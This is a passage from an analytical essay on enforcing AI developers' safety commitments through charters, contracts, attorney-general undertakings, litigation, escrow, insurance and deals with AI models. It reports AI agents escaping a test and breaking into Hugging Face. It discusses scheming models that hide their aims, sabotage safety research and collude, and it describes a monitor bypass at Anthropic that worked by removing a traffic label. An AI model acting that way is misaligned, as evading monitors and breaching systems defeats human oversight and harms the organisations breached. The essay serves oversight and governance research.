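The wording leaves OpenAI plenty of room to avoid acting on this commitment. The company would first have to judge a competitor to be value-aligned, a term it did not define. It also did not say whose forecast of the competitor's success would count. If OpenAI gave a rival a 40 per cent chance of success within two years and the rival gave itself 60 per cent, nobody could show at the time that either was wrong. "Assisting" might mean anything from sharing safety research to handing over staff and computing power.

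The pledge may also fail to apply in a close race, which is when racing is most dangerous. Suppose OpenAI and two rivals each have a 60 per cent chance of building AGI within two years. Both rivals meet the suggested trigger, but neither is clearly ahead of OpenAI, so OpenAI could say it has nobody to assist. Amodei's remark that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart suggests that close races are normal.

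OpenAI named nobody who could make it keep the pledge. It still cited the pledge in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, along with a cap on shareholders' returns, as part of a structure meant to align its incentives with a good outcome. In May 2025, OpenAI announced plans that would remove the cap.

The pledge gained some official backing that October, when both attorneys general insisted on keeping the Charter as the set of principles by which the restructured company would pursue its mission. A lawyer in the Delaware attorney general's office called this "one of the key concessions that we got", according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), an analysis by a former OpenAI employee and several legal advocates. The statement also notes that the pledge would legally bind the company only if it were in its certificate of incorporation, which it isn't. An attorney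 general could probably object if OpenAI deleted the Charter, but would find it much harder to object if OpenAI kept the text and never judged that a rival qualified.

In April 2026 OpenAI published new principles that left out the pledge, and Euronews (2026) reported that the company would no longer step aside for a safer project. That may overstate the change, since the Charter on OpenAI's website still contained the clause in June. But the company's thinking had clearly moved away from it. Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote that month that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that makes people do crazy things, and that the answer was to share the technology widely so that no one has the ring. Putting OpenAI's resources behind a single project, as the pledge envisaged, would concentrate the technology instead.

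### A contract that depended on the arrival of AGI

When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI agreed to license it some "pre-AGI technologies". Under one clause, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, the programmer Willison (2026) followed the clause through seven years of company announcements and press reports.

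The AGI clause in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft was a commercial trigger, not a safety one, but it had some value for the public. Not For Private Gain pointed out that because Microsoft had no claim on AGI, OpenAI remained free not to sell it if that was best for humanity.

The Charter's definition of AGI is too vague to apply easily in a contract. It does not specify which jobs count, how well a system must do them or who compares the system with humans. In 2023, OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed on a more concrete test, under which OpenAI would have AGI only when it had systems that could generate the maximum profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion. The Information, a technology publication, reported this in December 2024, based on documents OpenAI had given to investors.

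Profit is easier to measure than general intelligence, but the two are different things. A system that outperformed people at most work might earn little if rivals sold similar systems cheaply, while a popular product without that ability might earn a lot. xAI's honesty threshold has the same weakness. The definition also depended on the ability to generate the profits, so the companies could still have disagreed about a forecast before any money came in.

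Each company also had a financial reason to read the definition its own way. *OpenAI has an AGI problem*, a press article on the contract, observed that OpenAI stood to regain control of its technology by declaring AGI early, while Microsoft stood to gain by making a declaration harder. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration, as OpenAI announced in *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership*. The panel could act only after OpenAI had declared AGI, so it protected Microsoft against a false declaration but could not have acted if OpenAI had reached AGI and not declared it.

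Under the same agreement, less depended on the panel. Microsoft kept its rights to models and products through 2032, including models built after AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. Microsoft was in a strong position to negotiate because OpenAI needed its consent to restructure. According to *OpenAI has an AGI problem*, OpenAI stood to lose as much as $10 billion in funding if it did not restructure by the end of the year.

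On 27 February 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft stated that the definition of AGI and the process for establishing it were unchanged. Two months later they amended the contract. Microsoft's licence, still running through 2032, became non-exclusive, and Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of revenue. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share through 2030, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison took that phrase to mean that the AGI clause was no longer in effect, and The Verge reached the same conclusion. The companies did not say so outright, but it is the natural reading, at least for the payments.

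Two companies might prefer to drop such a clause because both would avoid the cost of a dispute over it. Suppose that a declaration, if it succeeded, would move rights worth $20 billion from Microsoft to OpenAI, that both companies give it an even chance of succeeding, and that a dispute would cost each of them $1 billion. (These figures are invented.) OpenAI would expect to gain $9 billion from a dispute (10 − 1), and Microsoft would expect to lose $11 billion (10 + 1). If they instead drop the clause and Microsoft makes concessions worth $10 billion, each is $1 billion better off than it would expect to be after a dispute.

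That is a good result when only the two companies have anything at stake. If the clause also protected the public, the companies would still make the same decision, because they would not count harm to outsiders. A safety trigger in a contract will therefore last only as long as at least one party wants to keep it.

In September 2026, less than five months after the amendment, OpenAI launched its most capable model with the words "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Under the October 2025 terms, Microsoft's lawyers would have wanted to know whether that counted as a declaration of AGI, but after the amendment it seems to have been only a slogan.

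### What OpenAI promised Delaware and California

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit based in California. Attorneys general supervise charities on the public's behalf, and in Delaware the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries. OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings opened a review in October 2024 after learning that OpenAI planned to become a for-profit business.

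OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control of the business, but dropped that plan after Jennings and her Californian counterpart, Rob Bonta, intervened. In October 2025, in return for the undertakings, they accepted a version in which the nonprofit, called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the directors of OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public purpose). The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), a signed agreement, contains the undertakings to California.

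The most important undertakings concern the Safety and Security Committee, the board committee that can review release decisions under the Preparedness Framework. It belongs to the nonprofit and has four members, led by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. Kolter told the Associated Press that its remit covers the whole range of safety concerns, from weapons of mass destruction to users' mental health, according to UNB, a Bangladeshi news agency. In September 2024, before it made the undertakings, OpenAI gave the committee authority to delay a release, as Peters reported for The Verge. The undertakings prevent the company from quietly taking that authority away.

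The committee oversees safety and security in the development and deployment of models, and has an effective right of approval over the company's actions in this area. It can require safeguards, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even if the model is within OpenAI's risk thresholds. If OpenAI lowered its requirements because a rival had released a dangerous model, the committee could therefore still withhold approval.

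The wording suggests that the most the committee can do is stop a release. It may have broader powers, since its oversight includes development, but the board resolution of September 2024 that sets out its detailed powers has not been published by OpenAI. The difference matters because most of the agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on a model that OpenAI never meant to release.

The undertakings also give the committee the power to act but do not say when it must, so without breaking any specific promise it could do nothing while a badly misaligned model went on sale. The closest they come to an obligation is a rule that, on safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, and must ignore the financial interests of shareholders. For those decisions, C should not include lost sales.

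In practice, a director could still take competition into account by treating it as part of the mission. OpenAI also states in the Charter that it must be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities to be effective. A director who believes this can argue in good faith that a long pause would harm humanity by leaving AI development to others, and an attorney general would find it hard to prove that the real motive was money.

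### Who sits on the boards

Critics doubted that the nonprofit would ever use its powers. When the restructuring took effect, all but one of the nonprofit's directors also sat on the company's board. The undertakings require only two directors, including the committee's chair, to be off the company's board within a year. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory", saying there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025)).

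Not For Private Gain took a more favourable view, calling the approval right the most important improvement on OpenAI's original proposal. But it said part-time directors could not realistically supervise a company with thousands of employees, and recommended full-time staff and outside experts for the committee. It also pointed to the nonprofit's financial incentive to hurry. The nonprofit's 26 per cent stake in the company was then worth about $130 billion, and the nonprofit will receive more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years.

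The committee can also act only on what it knows. Kolter may attend all the company's board meetings and receives all the safety information its directors receive. But OpenAI's leaders missed the warning signs before the July intrusion, so they had little to pass on to a board.

### Notice duties and the right to sue

Most of the notice duties are about corporate structure. OpenAI must give California at least 21 days' written notice before the nonprofit agrees to a change of control, a change in the company's mission, a reduction in its own power over the company, or a move of either headquarters out of the state. California's attorney general can hire experts to review such a plan at OpenAI's expense. OpenAI must also notify California before any material change to the committee's authority, and Delaware before significant changes in governance.

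The California agreement has no comparable clause requiring OpenAI to report an escape by an AI agent or an alarming test result. Senior executives must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and members of a nonprofit board committee must be available twice a year. OpenAI must provide timely information about its operations for these meetings. That requirement might cover an incident, but a company that wanted to disclose little could argue that it does not.

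The agreement is between OpenAI and the attorney general, and it sends disputes to the Superior Court in San Francisco. It gives customers, employees and rivals no right to sue. It also sets no penalty for a breach, so a judge would have to decide what OpenAI should do or pay.

OpenAI's agreement with the attorney general is stronger than a company policy because it can end only with the written consent of both sides. Anthropic's board could vote to withdraw the company's pledge to pause, but OpenAI needs the consent of an elected official whose job is to protect the public. A later attorney general might give that consent, but would at least be accountable for the decision.

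The attorneys general can also act if the nonprofit's directors neglect their general duties. Not For Private Gain says that, in principle, they could intervene if the committee, for commercial reasons, failed to halt a dangerous release. They would need to know the committee's reasons, so the paper recommends written records made at the time of the decision.

### What happened to these powers in 2026

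No public evidence shows that the committee ordered a halt in 2026. The most likely case is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI withheld in September. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, who said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", but does not mention the committee. The committee may have privately advised against release, or staff may have held the model back because they expected the committee to refuse. A veto can affect decisions even if the committee never uses it, but outsiders then cannot tell whether the committee is having any effect.

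In August the attorneys general of 15 states, not including Delaware or California, wrote to OpenAI about the Hugging Face intrusion. They demanded that it stop the kind of testing that had led to the breach until it could show that it could test safely, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. This was a fairly well-formed demand for a pause, with a condition for resuming, but the letter could not compel OpenAI to comply.

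Bonta opened a formal investigation in September and then served a subpoena (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026)). On 16 November he sued the nonprofit and the company. He alleged that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight, and that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" (California Department of Justice, *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*). He blamed a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026)).

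The legal grounds on the complaint's first page are California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, which apply to any business, so Bonta did not need the undertakings to bring these claims. The laws also cover the testing of unreleased models, which the committee's power over releases does not cover. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

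OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. It pointed to the technical reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since July. These will help OpenAI somewhat in a dispute about future risk, but they do not address the claim that it should have contained its agents from the start. The court has not yet tested any of these allegations.

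Bonta also alleges that OpenAI's assurances about safety were deceptive. If he wins on this point, a developer could face penalties for a voluntary safety policy that misled the public about what the company was doing, even if nobody could enforce the policy as a promise. In the earlier inequality, P would no longer be zero for such policies, but companies might respond by publishing vaguer ones.

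### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk tried to enforce OpenAI's founding promises as a private citizen. He helped set up OpenAI in 2015 and gave it $38 million through an intermediary, then left its board in 2018 and later founded a rival, xAI. In 2024 he sued OpenAI, Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, and later added Microsoft. He argued that they had "stolen a charity" by building a for-profit business out of a nonprofit meant to benefit humanity. His claims included breach of charitable trust, meaning that OpenAI had diverted gifts from their charitable purpose, and unjust enrichment, meaning that the defendants had unfairly profited. The suit centered on OpenAI's nonprofit purpose, not on the Charter's pledge to assist a rival.

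A private claimant in such a case first has to show standing, the right to bring the claim. American law generally leaves the enforcement of charitable promises to attorneys general. A charity for all of humanity has billions of beneficiaries, and courts do not want to hear claims from each of them. Donors usually give up control of a gift unless they keep some right in it, and standing is even harder to show for a donor who gave through an intermediary. Musk's case reached a jury, but the jury decided it on timing, so the verdict does little to show whether another donor could sue.

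Musk asked for $150 billion in damages, Altman's removal and the reversal of the 2025 restructuring, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. On 18 May 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, nine jurors unanimously found that he had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it at once and dismissed all his claims. She did not rule on whether OpenAI had broken its promises.

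The law allows three years for a claim of breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. The jury therefore considered whether any harm to Musk had occurred before August 2021 for the first claim, August 2022 for the second and November 2021 for a third (International Business Times Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026)). Musk said he had understood the full extent of the change only in 2023. OpenAI answered that someone so close to its early workings should have known far sooner.

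The dispute arose partly because OpenAI changed gradually. It created its commercial subsidiary in 2019 and took Microsoft's investment the same year, while the nonprofit remained in control. Someone who sued then might well have been told that nothing had gone wrong yet. A general promise to serve humanity has no obvious date of breach, so a lawsuit can easily be premature at first and too late afterwards. A promise with a specific trigger and a deadline would avoid most of the argument about timing.

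Musk called the outcome a technicality and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. His company xAI's appeal to the same court in the summer is part of a separate case about trade secrets. Even if the court overturns the finding on timing, Musk will still have to prove that OpenAI broke a promise he is entitled to enforce.

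## How a contract with an outside party could bind a developer

A contract can prevent arguments like those in Musk's lawsuit by naming who may sue and setting a deadline for the promised action. No AI developer seems to have signed a contract that obliges it to respond to signs of misalignment, and nobody seems to have published a draft of one.

The nearest published model is *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020), which proposes that AI companies bind themselves to donate part of their profits if those profits ever become enormous, for instance above 1 per cent of world economic output. Like a promise to pause, this commitment would require little of a company until the condition was met, and then a great deal.

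### An illustrative contract

Suppose a developer signs a contract with an independent nonprofit, the "outside body", on the following terms. They are invented for illustration and worded much more plainly than a real contract.

| Clause | Terms |
|---|---|
| Exchange | The outside body recruits, pays and keeps on call a panel of three assessors. In return, the developer makes the promises below, which it may advertise. |
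| Trigger | The panel finds it more likely than not that a model has entered a real organisation's systems without permission, copied its own weights to an unapproved place, or disabled its activity logs after being told not to. Events during tests count. |
| Evidence | The developer keeps its logs for a year and hands over any that the panel requests within 24 hours. If it fails to, the panel may assume that they support a finding. |
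| Action | Within 48 hours of a finding, the developer suspends all internal use of the model, except for investigation and repairs that the panel approves. |
| Resuming | The developer may resume once the panel accepts that it has found the cause and tested a remedy. The panel answers each request within 14 days. |
| Money | The developer places $200 million in escrow, an account that a neutral bank holds and pays out only on agreed conditions. For each day of unapproved use after the deadline, the bank pays the outside body $10 million. |
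| Confidentiality | The panel keeps technical details secret, but within seven days it publishes each finding and says whether the developer complied. |
| Changes and ending | The contract lasts three years. A change needs both signatures and 60 days' public notice, and cannot take effect while a finding is open. |

### From signing to expiry

A court will usually enforce a promise only if the promisor gets something in return (consideration). The developer here gets a standing panel, which should be enough. O’Keefe and colleagues also argued that a one-sided promise to donate would be binding in the United States, because courts there enforce some promises that others have relied on and are especially willing to enforce promises to charities. The developer and the outside body should not count on the same treatment, because a promise to suspend a model is not a donation.

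The trigger must be definite enough for an outsider to apply. *Proposal*, an online post, suggested that AI companies promise to pause work for perhaps four months on any "agentic" system that tries to persuade them to improve it further, but conceded that the conditions, especially the word "agentic", would need concrete definitions. The illustrative contract avoids this problem by listing acts, but it would still produce disputes, such as whether an agent had permission to log in to another company's server with a password that somebody left in a public file. A developer might also retrain a suspended model for a day and present it as a new one, so the contract should cover every model derived from the same weights.

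The developer holds almost all the evidence needed to prove a breach. *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, a law student's analysis of how English courts would treat the 2020 proposal, notes that anyone suing would need internal messages and technical records, which the developer might deliberately obscure. It considers whether regular disclosure, or an agreed list of acts that count as a breach, would make proof easier. They probably would, and the presumption against a developer that withholds its logs would also help. But these measures work only if someone notices the event, and in July 2026 one at OpenAI went unnoticed for more than a week.

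Those logs would reveal trade secrets and unfixed security flaws, so the panel's members would have to accept secrecy terms, as outside evaluators do. Broad terms could prevent the panel from telling anyone that the developer had ignored it, so the contract requires the panel to publish its bare finding. If the developer is publicly traded, a finding could move its share price, and the members would have to avoid trading on what they found.

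A more serious weakness is that the two parties can agree to amend the contract. OpenAI and Microsoft appear to have dropped their AGI clause by mutual consent, and the outside body might likewise agree to weaker terms, particularly if the developer had become its main donor. Public notice gives critics 60 days to object, but they can't block the change. Requiring the consent of someone with different interests, such as a public official, would be safer.

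The contract also ends after three years, perhaps just as the developer's models become dangerous. A longer term would reduce that risk but commit the parties to a list of acts that may soon be outdated. The developer could effectively leave early by transferring the model to a company that had not signed. O'Keefe and colleagues would have the parent company sign on behalf of its subsidiaries. They thought a company could not escape their clause by selling the technology, because the sale price would count as profit. A promise to suspend lacks that protection, so the illustrative contract would also need a clause barring any transfer of the weights unless the recipient signs too.

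### Who suffers the loss

A court normally awards the injured party enough money to put it where it would have been if the other side had kept the contract. If the developer goes on using a suspended model, the outside body loses almost nothing, and the people in danger are not parties to the contract. Even if the outside body could claim for a future disaster, *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem* notes that English courts ignore a lost chance that is no more than "remote speculation". A judge who thinks catastrophic misalignment is far-fetched might treat the whole claim that way.

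People outside a contract can generally sue on it only if the parties intended to give them that right, and courts hesitate to find that intention in a promise that protects the public at large. The contract can remove the doubt by naming who may sue. O'Keefe and colleagues borrow the legal scholar Geoffrey Manne's proposal that charities give chosen outsiders, called contract plaintiffs, the right to monitor and sue their managers. A developer could give the same right to a university or a consumer group. That would settle who may sue, but a university would have no more measurable loss than the outside body.

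When losses are hard to measure, the parties to a contract usually agree on a sum beforehand. American courts generally enforce that sum only if it is reasonable in light of the expected or actual loss and the difficulty of proving it. An unreasonably large sum is an unenforceable penalty. The Court of Appeals of Washington (1989) quoted this standard rule from the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of American law. In an employment case published by Maryland Courts, a company called Willard had set its damages at $50,000, partly by copying the contract of a "friendly competitor". The trial court held this to be a penalty and awarded $1.

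The payment of $10 million a day in the illustrative contract is vulnerable to the same attack. If a breach costs the outside body $50,000 a day in extra work for its panel, the agreed sum is 200 times its loss. The payment may be easier to defend under English law, where courts ask whether the sum is out of all proportion to the innocent party's "legitimate interest" in performance. A safety charity could argue that its interest is the suspension itself. The parties could instead describe the payment as a conditional donation, to make it more like the charitable promises that American courts favour. But courts tend to judge a clause by its effect rather than its label, and a gift that falls due only when the donor breaks a rule closely resembles a penalty.

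Unless payment is reliable, a developer may break the contract because this is cheaper than keeping it, which lawyers call efficient breach. Suppose that suspension costs the developer $4 million a day. Setting aside its reputation and its own interest in safety, it gains by continuing whenever it thinks the chance of losing the $10 million daily payment is below 40 per cent. The escrow fund must also exceed the cost of the longest suspension that the contract is meant to secure. At $10 million a day, a $200 million fund is empty after 20 days, while a 60-day suspension would cost the developer $240 million. A developer that expected so long a suspension would lose less by continuing, even if it were certain to forfeit the whole fund.

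### Ordering a developer to stop

The outside body would rather have the model stopped than receive money, so it would ask the court for an injunction, an order requiring the developer to stop. Courts are reluctant to grant one when money would be an adequate remedy. In Delaware, as O'Keefe and colleagues explain, a party seeking a permanent injunction must win its case, show harm that money could not fairly repair, and persuade the judge that fairness favours the order. Harm counts as beyond repair by money when the amount of damages would be speculative. The uncertainty that makes damages so small is therefore an argument for an injunction, and judges may also consider harm to the public. The agreed payment weakens that argument, because the developer can reply that the parties have already agreed what it would pay for a breach. The contract should say that the payment does not replace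 the duty to stop.

Courts sometimes order a company to give up control. In March 2026 a Delaware judge ruled against Krafton, which had bought a game studio for $500 million and promised up to $250 million more if the studio did well, according to A&O Shearman's *Delaware Court of Chancery Reinstates CEO After AI-Aided Earnout Takeover*. The contract guaranteed the studio's executives operational control. When internal forecasts showed that the extra payment was likely, Krafton's chief executive looked for a way to avoid it. His legal team warned him that Krafton would still owe the money if it dismissed the executives for cause. He then consulted an AI chatbot and set up a task force called "Project X", according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *How a Buyer’s AI Conversations Sank Its Earnout Avoidance Strategy*. The judge ordered a remedy designed to return control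 to the studio's chief executive.

The case is encouraging for anyone who wants to enforce a precise promise. But the company also tried to escape a contingent promise as soon as the condition looked likely to be met. Suspending a model would be harder to supervise than reinstating an executive, because the executive will complain if he loses his powers again. With a model, somebody would have to keep checking that no copy was running in any of the developer's data centres.

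Courts are also slow. California sued OpenAI four months after the intrusion into Hugging Face, and the case then still had to be heard. Even the panel's timetable is too slow for an emergency. In OpenAI's replay of the July events, its new monitors raised an alert a little over 30 hours before the agents broke in. If a panel had made its finding at that moment, a developer with 48 hours to comply might still have been within its deadline when the break-in occurred. A contract of this kind suits decisions about whether to keep using a model after an event, but a developer needs something like OpenAI's 30-minute rule to stop the event itself.

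### Whether directors may sign

Directors owe duties to their company, and a shareholder might object that they had no right to give an outsider power over its main asset. O'Keefe and colleagues concluded that American directors can legally sign a windfall clause because its expected cost is low and goodwill has value. In their example, a company has a 1 per cent chance of eventually owing $488 billion a year. After discounting for time, the expected cost is about $650 million, roughly 60 per cent more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015.

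The illustrative contract looks cheap by comparison, since a one in ten chance of a 30-day suspension at $4 million a day has an expected cost of $12 million. But the windfall clause takes money only from a company that has become extremely rich, whereas a suspension could come when a developer is short of cash and behind its rivals. The directors should therefore record, when they sign, what they expect the contract to cost and why they think it is worthwhile.

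The choice of partner can also affect whether the contract is valid. In *Wagner v. BRP Group, Inc.* (2024), a founder held rights to approve certain company decisions in advance. The Delaware Court of Chancery found that one such term unlawfully restricted the board's authority as part of a governance agreement, but could well be valid in a commercial one. Delaware loosened its statute later that year for agreements with shareholders, but a developer would still be safer signing with a body that provides a real service.

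A shareholder might wait until the trigger fires and then ask a court to block the suspension. O'Keefe and colleagues think such a challenge would probably fail. Judges protect innocent parties who hold contractual rights, and a shareholder has only about three years from signing to sue. Their argument was about a payment to charity, though, and a judge who weighs the public interest could find a suspension easier to defend than a gift.

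### What escrow and arbitration can fix

If the developer's money is held in escrow and the bank must pay it out as soon as the panel certifies a breach, the developer has to sue to get it back, and the outside body needn't prove its loss or collect from an unwilling debtor. Arbitration, in which the parties choose private judges, can be much faster than a court if the arbitrators are already appointed and on call. English courts rarely overturn a decision that a contract leaves to an agreed expert, according to *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, so a specialist panel could also replace a judge who knows little about AI. The paper also warns that a developer would press for sceptics on the panel.

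| Obstacle | What helps | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| The outside body has no measurable loss | A fixed payment from escrow | A court may call it a penalty and order repayment |
| The people at risk have not signed | Naming outsiders who may sue | They must learn of the breach |
| Judges may doubt the danger | A panel of specialists | Both sides will fight over its membership |
| Courts are slow | Arbitrators on call | Only a court can compel a developer that ignores them |
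| The developer refuses to pay | Money already with the bank | The fund can run out |
| Both parties want to drop the promise | A third party whose consent they need | That party may agree |

An automatic payment does not switch off a model. If the payment is $200 million, a developer that considers its lead worth more than that will pay and keep running the model. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), a paper on agreements that software can enforce, discusses contracts between AI agents and distinguishes compensation, which deals with the consequences of a failure, from a technical guarantee, which concerns whether the failure can happen at all.

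### Insurers, investors, suppliers and customers

Other outsiders could promise to withdraw something they supply if a developer fails to respond to evidence of misalignment. This would not require them to prove that the developer had injured them.

An insurer could agree to cover damage by AI agents but exclude any model that stays in use after a panel's finding. Suppose the policy covers $500 million and the chance of a claim that large is 1 per cent in the following month. If the developer keeps using the model, it takes on an extra expected cost of $5 million, far less than the $120 million it would lose from a month's suspension at the earlier rate. The exclusion would therefore matter mainly to directors or lenders who refuse to let a company operate uninsured. The insurer could also reward good practice before anything goes wrong by charging less to a developer that accepts outside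 checks. In either case, the premium reflects only the claims that the developer might have to pay, so it would leave out most of the harm from a disaster that bankrupted the developer.

Investors take on risk more directly in a catastrophe bond. They put money into a secure account and receive a high rate of interest, but lose some or all of their capital if a defined disaster occurs. Insurers use these bonds for hurricanes and earthquakes. An AI bond could pay out on a panel's finding, before anyone had measured the damage. The interest rate would also indicate how risky investors thought the bond was. If they demanded 8 per cent above the safe rate where they had once accepted 3, that would suggest they thought a payout had become more likely. If the developer received the payout, however, it would be insured against its own carelessness, so the money should go to victims or to an independent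 safety fund. Deposits, bonds and insurance all depend on which events they cover and what evidence establishes a claim, so lawyers for the investors and the victims would again argue over whether a model was misaligned or merely misconfigured.

A cloud company has more immediate power, because it runs the computers. Its contract with a developer could let it suspend service within hours of a finding of misalignment. Without such a term, cutting the developer off might breach the contract. The cloud company would lose revenue by suspending service, and might own shares in the developer, so it has reasons to wait. A developer with its own data centres could ignore the threat of suspension.

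*A red line and oversight framework for government AI* proposes using the same power in the other direction. An AI supplier would run certain sensitive government applications only in the cloud, where it could monitor and suspend them. The proposal is about misuse by governments, but it shows why suspension rights depend on where a model runs. A supplier cannot turn off a copy that it has delivered to run on the customer's own isolated machines.

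Customers could reserve the right to leave without penalty if a developer ignores a finding of misalignment. Losing one customer would hardly matter to a large developer, but if its 50 largest customers adopted the same clause, the sales it might lose by carrying on would make pausing look less expensive. The threat is credible only if the customers can switch to another model fairly quickly. Even then, it would only indirectly punish a developer for ignoring a finding about a model it uses only in-house, because that model has no customers.

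### Promises to the AI system itself

Some researchers would also make promises to the model, because a model that secretly has its own aims may hold the best evidence of them. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (2025) proposes compensating such a model for coming forward. A "schemer" is a model that hides its aims and acts strategically to further them, and an early one has no more than about a 1 per cent chance of gaining lasting power for itself. In return for compensation, it might stop sabotaging safety research, reveal security flaws and the signals that copies of a model use to collude, or demonstrate that it can deceive its monitors.

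A model cannot sue if its developer doesn't pay, because it is not a legal person. Redwood Research therefore proposes to create a foundation whose trustees would represent models' interests. The developer would donate money to the foundation and earmark it for a particular model, and the model and the trustees would together choose a harmless use for it. Most of the money would stay in escrow until people had better tools for judging whether the model had kept its side of the deal. Redwood Research admits that binding trustees to this purpose could be hard under present law, so it would also choose trustees who care about the mission.

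In *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs*, Nardo (2025) suggests that the developer sign a separate contract with each of several people whom the model trusts. Each person agrees to recommend publicly that AI systems work for the developer, and this serves as consideration. In return, the developer agrees to pay that person if the model behaves as promised and would spend the money acceptably. The people then promise the model that they will spend the money as it asks. The law would enforce the developer's promise to them but not their promise to the model. Nardo thinks a model might find this arrangement more credible than a right to sue, since it may doubt that human courts would side with it against people.

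Other proposals would change the law. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, in a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, would let highly capable AI systems make contracts, own property and bring certain basic claims for injury. *How to Count AIs* proposes an "A-corp", a company that humans own and AI systems run, which could sue in its own name. The foundation and individual contracts are also only proposals, but they have the advantage of needing no new statute.

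Whether a model would accept depends partly on how far it believes the offer. Let p be its chance of getting what it wants by scheming, W the value it puts on that outcome, V the value of the promised reward, and c its confidence that humans will pay. If it weighs expected value, it should prefer the deal when

cV > pW

Suppose p is 1 per cent, W is 100 and V is 5. If the model is 30 per cent confident that humans will keep their promise, the deal is worth 1.5 to it and scheming is worth 1. At 10 per cent confidence the deal is worth 0.5, and humans would have to offer more than 10 to make it worth more than scheming. But Redwood Research notes that an implausibly large offer makes the promise less believable.

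A model has good reasons to doubt an offer. Researchers routinely place models in simulated situations without telling them, and a developer has a motive to trick a model into confessing, as Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* (2026) points out. The developer also controls what the model sees, so it could fake the contract and the trustees' messages. The model usually forgets a negotiation once it ends, while the humans remember what the model revealed. Salib adds that confessing could still be a bad deal for the model, because the developer may respond by retraining it or never releasing it.

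Supporters have answers to some of these doubts. Developers could build a record of paying what they promised in small deals, and publish the arrangements so that later models learn of them in training. Transformer describes a proposal for formal honesty policies, under which a credible tag would mark genuine offers and a developer would compensate models it had deceived in safety tests. Developers could not then lie under that tag, even when a lie would make a useful test. Nardo argues that wide access to the world makes a model harder to fool, because a video call is harder to forge than an email. But wide access also makes a misaligned model harder to control, and Nardo accepts that safety and usefulness should settle how much access it gets.

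Researchers have made one small real payment under a deal with an AI model. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of Anthropic offered Claude 3 Opus a chance to object to tasks it disliked, in some cases with a donation of up to $4,000 to causes it chose. According to Transformer, the model took the deal more than 75 per cent of the time and the researchers donated $4,000. Offering money changed its behaviour no more than offering to take its objections directly to Fish. This suggests that a current model may respond to a credible chance to be heard, but it is weak evidence of how a capable schemer would act if it expected to gain from staying silent.

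If a developer offers $5,000 for each proof of past scheming, the offer might also give a model a reason to scheme, so that it has proof to sell. Harmless models may claim to be misaligned because the offer seems to invite it. A model that really is misaligned may be unable to prove it, according to a comment on *Making deals with early schemers*. Critics of Nardo's proposal object that it rewards the models best at manipulating people, and that prominent researchers should not feel indebted to a system that may be hostile.

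Redwood Research would pay only models that were really scheming and able to help, and would judge much of that later. A developer that has promised to suspend a model on evidence of misalignment cannot wait that long. It would have to treat a model's confession as a lead and ask its panel to look for logs or a repeatable demonstration before making a finding. The developer also has a reason not to offer payment for confessions at all, since a truthful one could require it to suspend its best model.

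## Evaluators working inside the companies

A panel of outsiders needs access to a model's activity logs to judge whether the model has disabled them. Outside testers have seldom had this access. Most have tested models remotely before release, so they have learned little about how an AI company controls the agents running on its own computers. An embedded evaluator works inside the company, usually in its offices, with nearly the same access as an employee.

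METR carried out the first assessment of this kind in March 2026, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a paper led by GovAI researchers. One METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to get past part of the system that monitors its internal agents. The monitors covered only traffic labelled as coming from Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and an agent could remove that label by changing one setting. METR said some of the flaws would have been "highly non-obvious" to anyone without technical knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

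An outsider with enough access can therefore find things that a developer has missed. It is harder for the outsider to decide that a developer has reached a trigger and to give that decision practical effect.

### The agreement of October 2026

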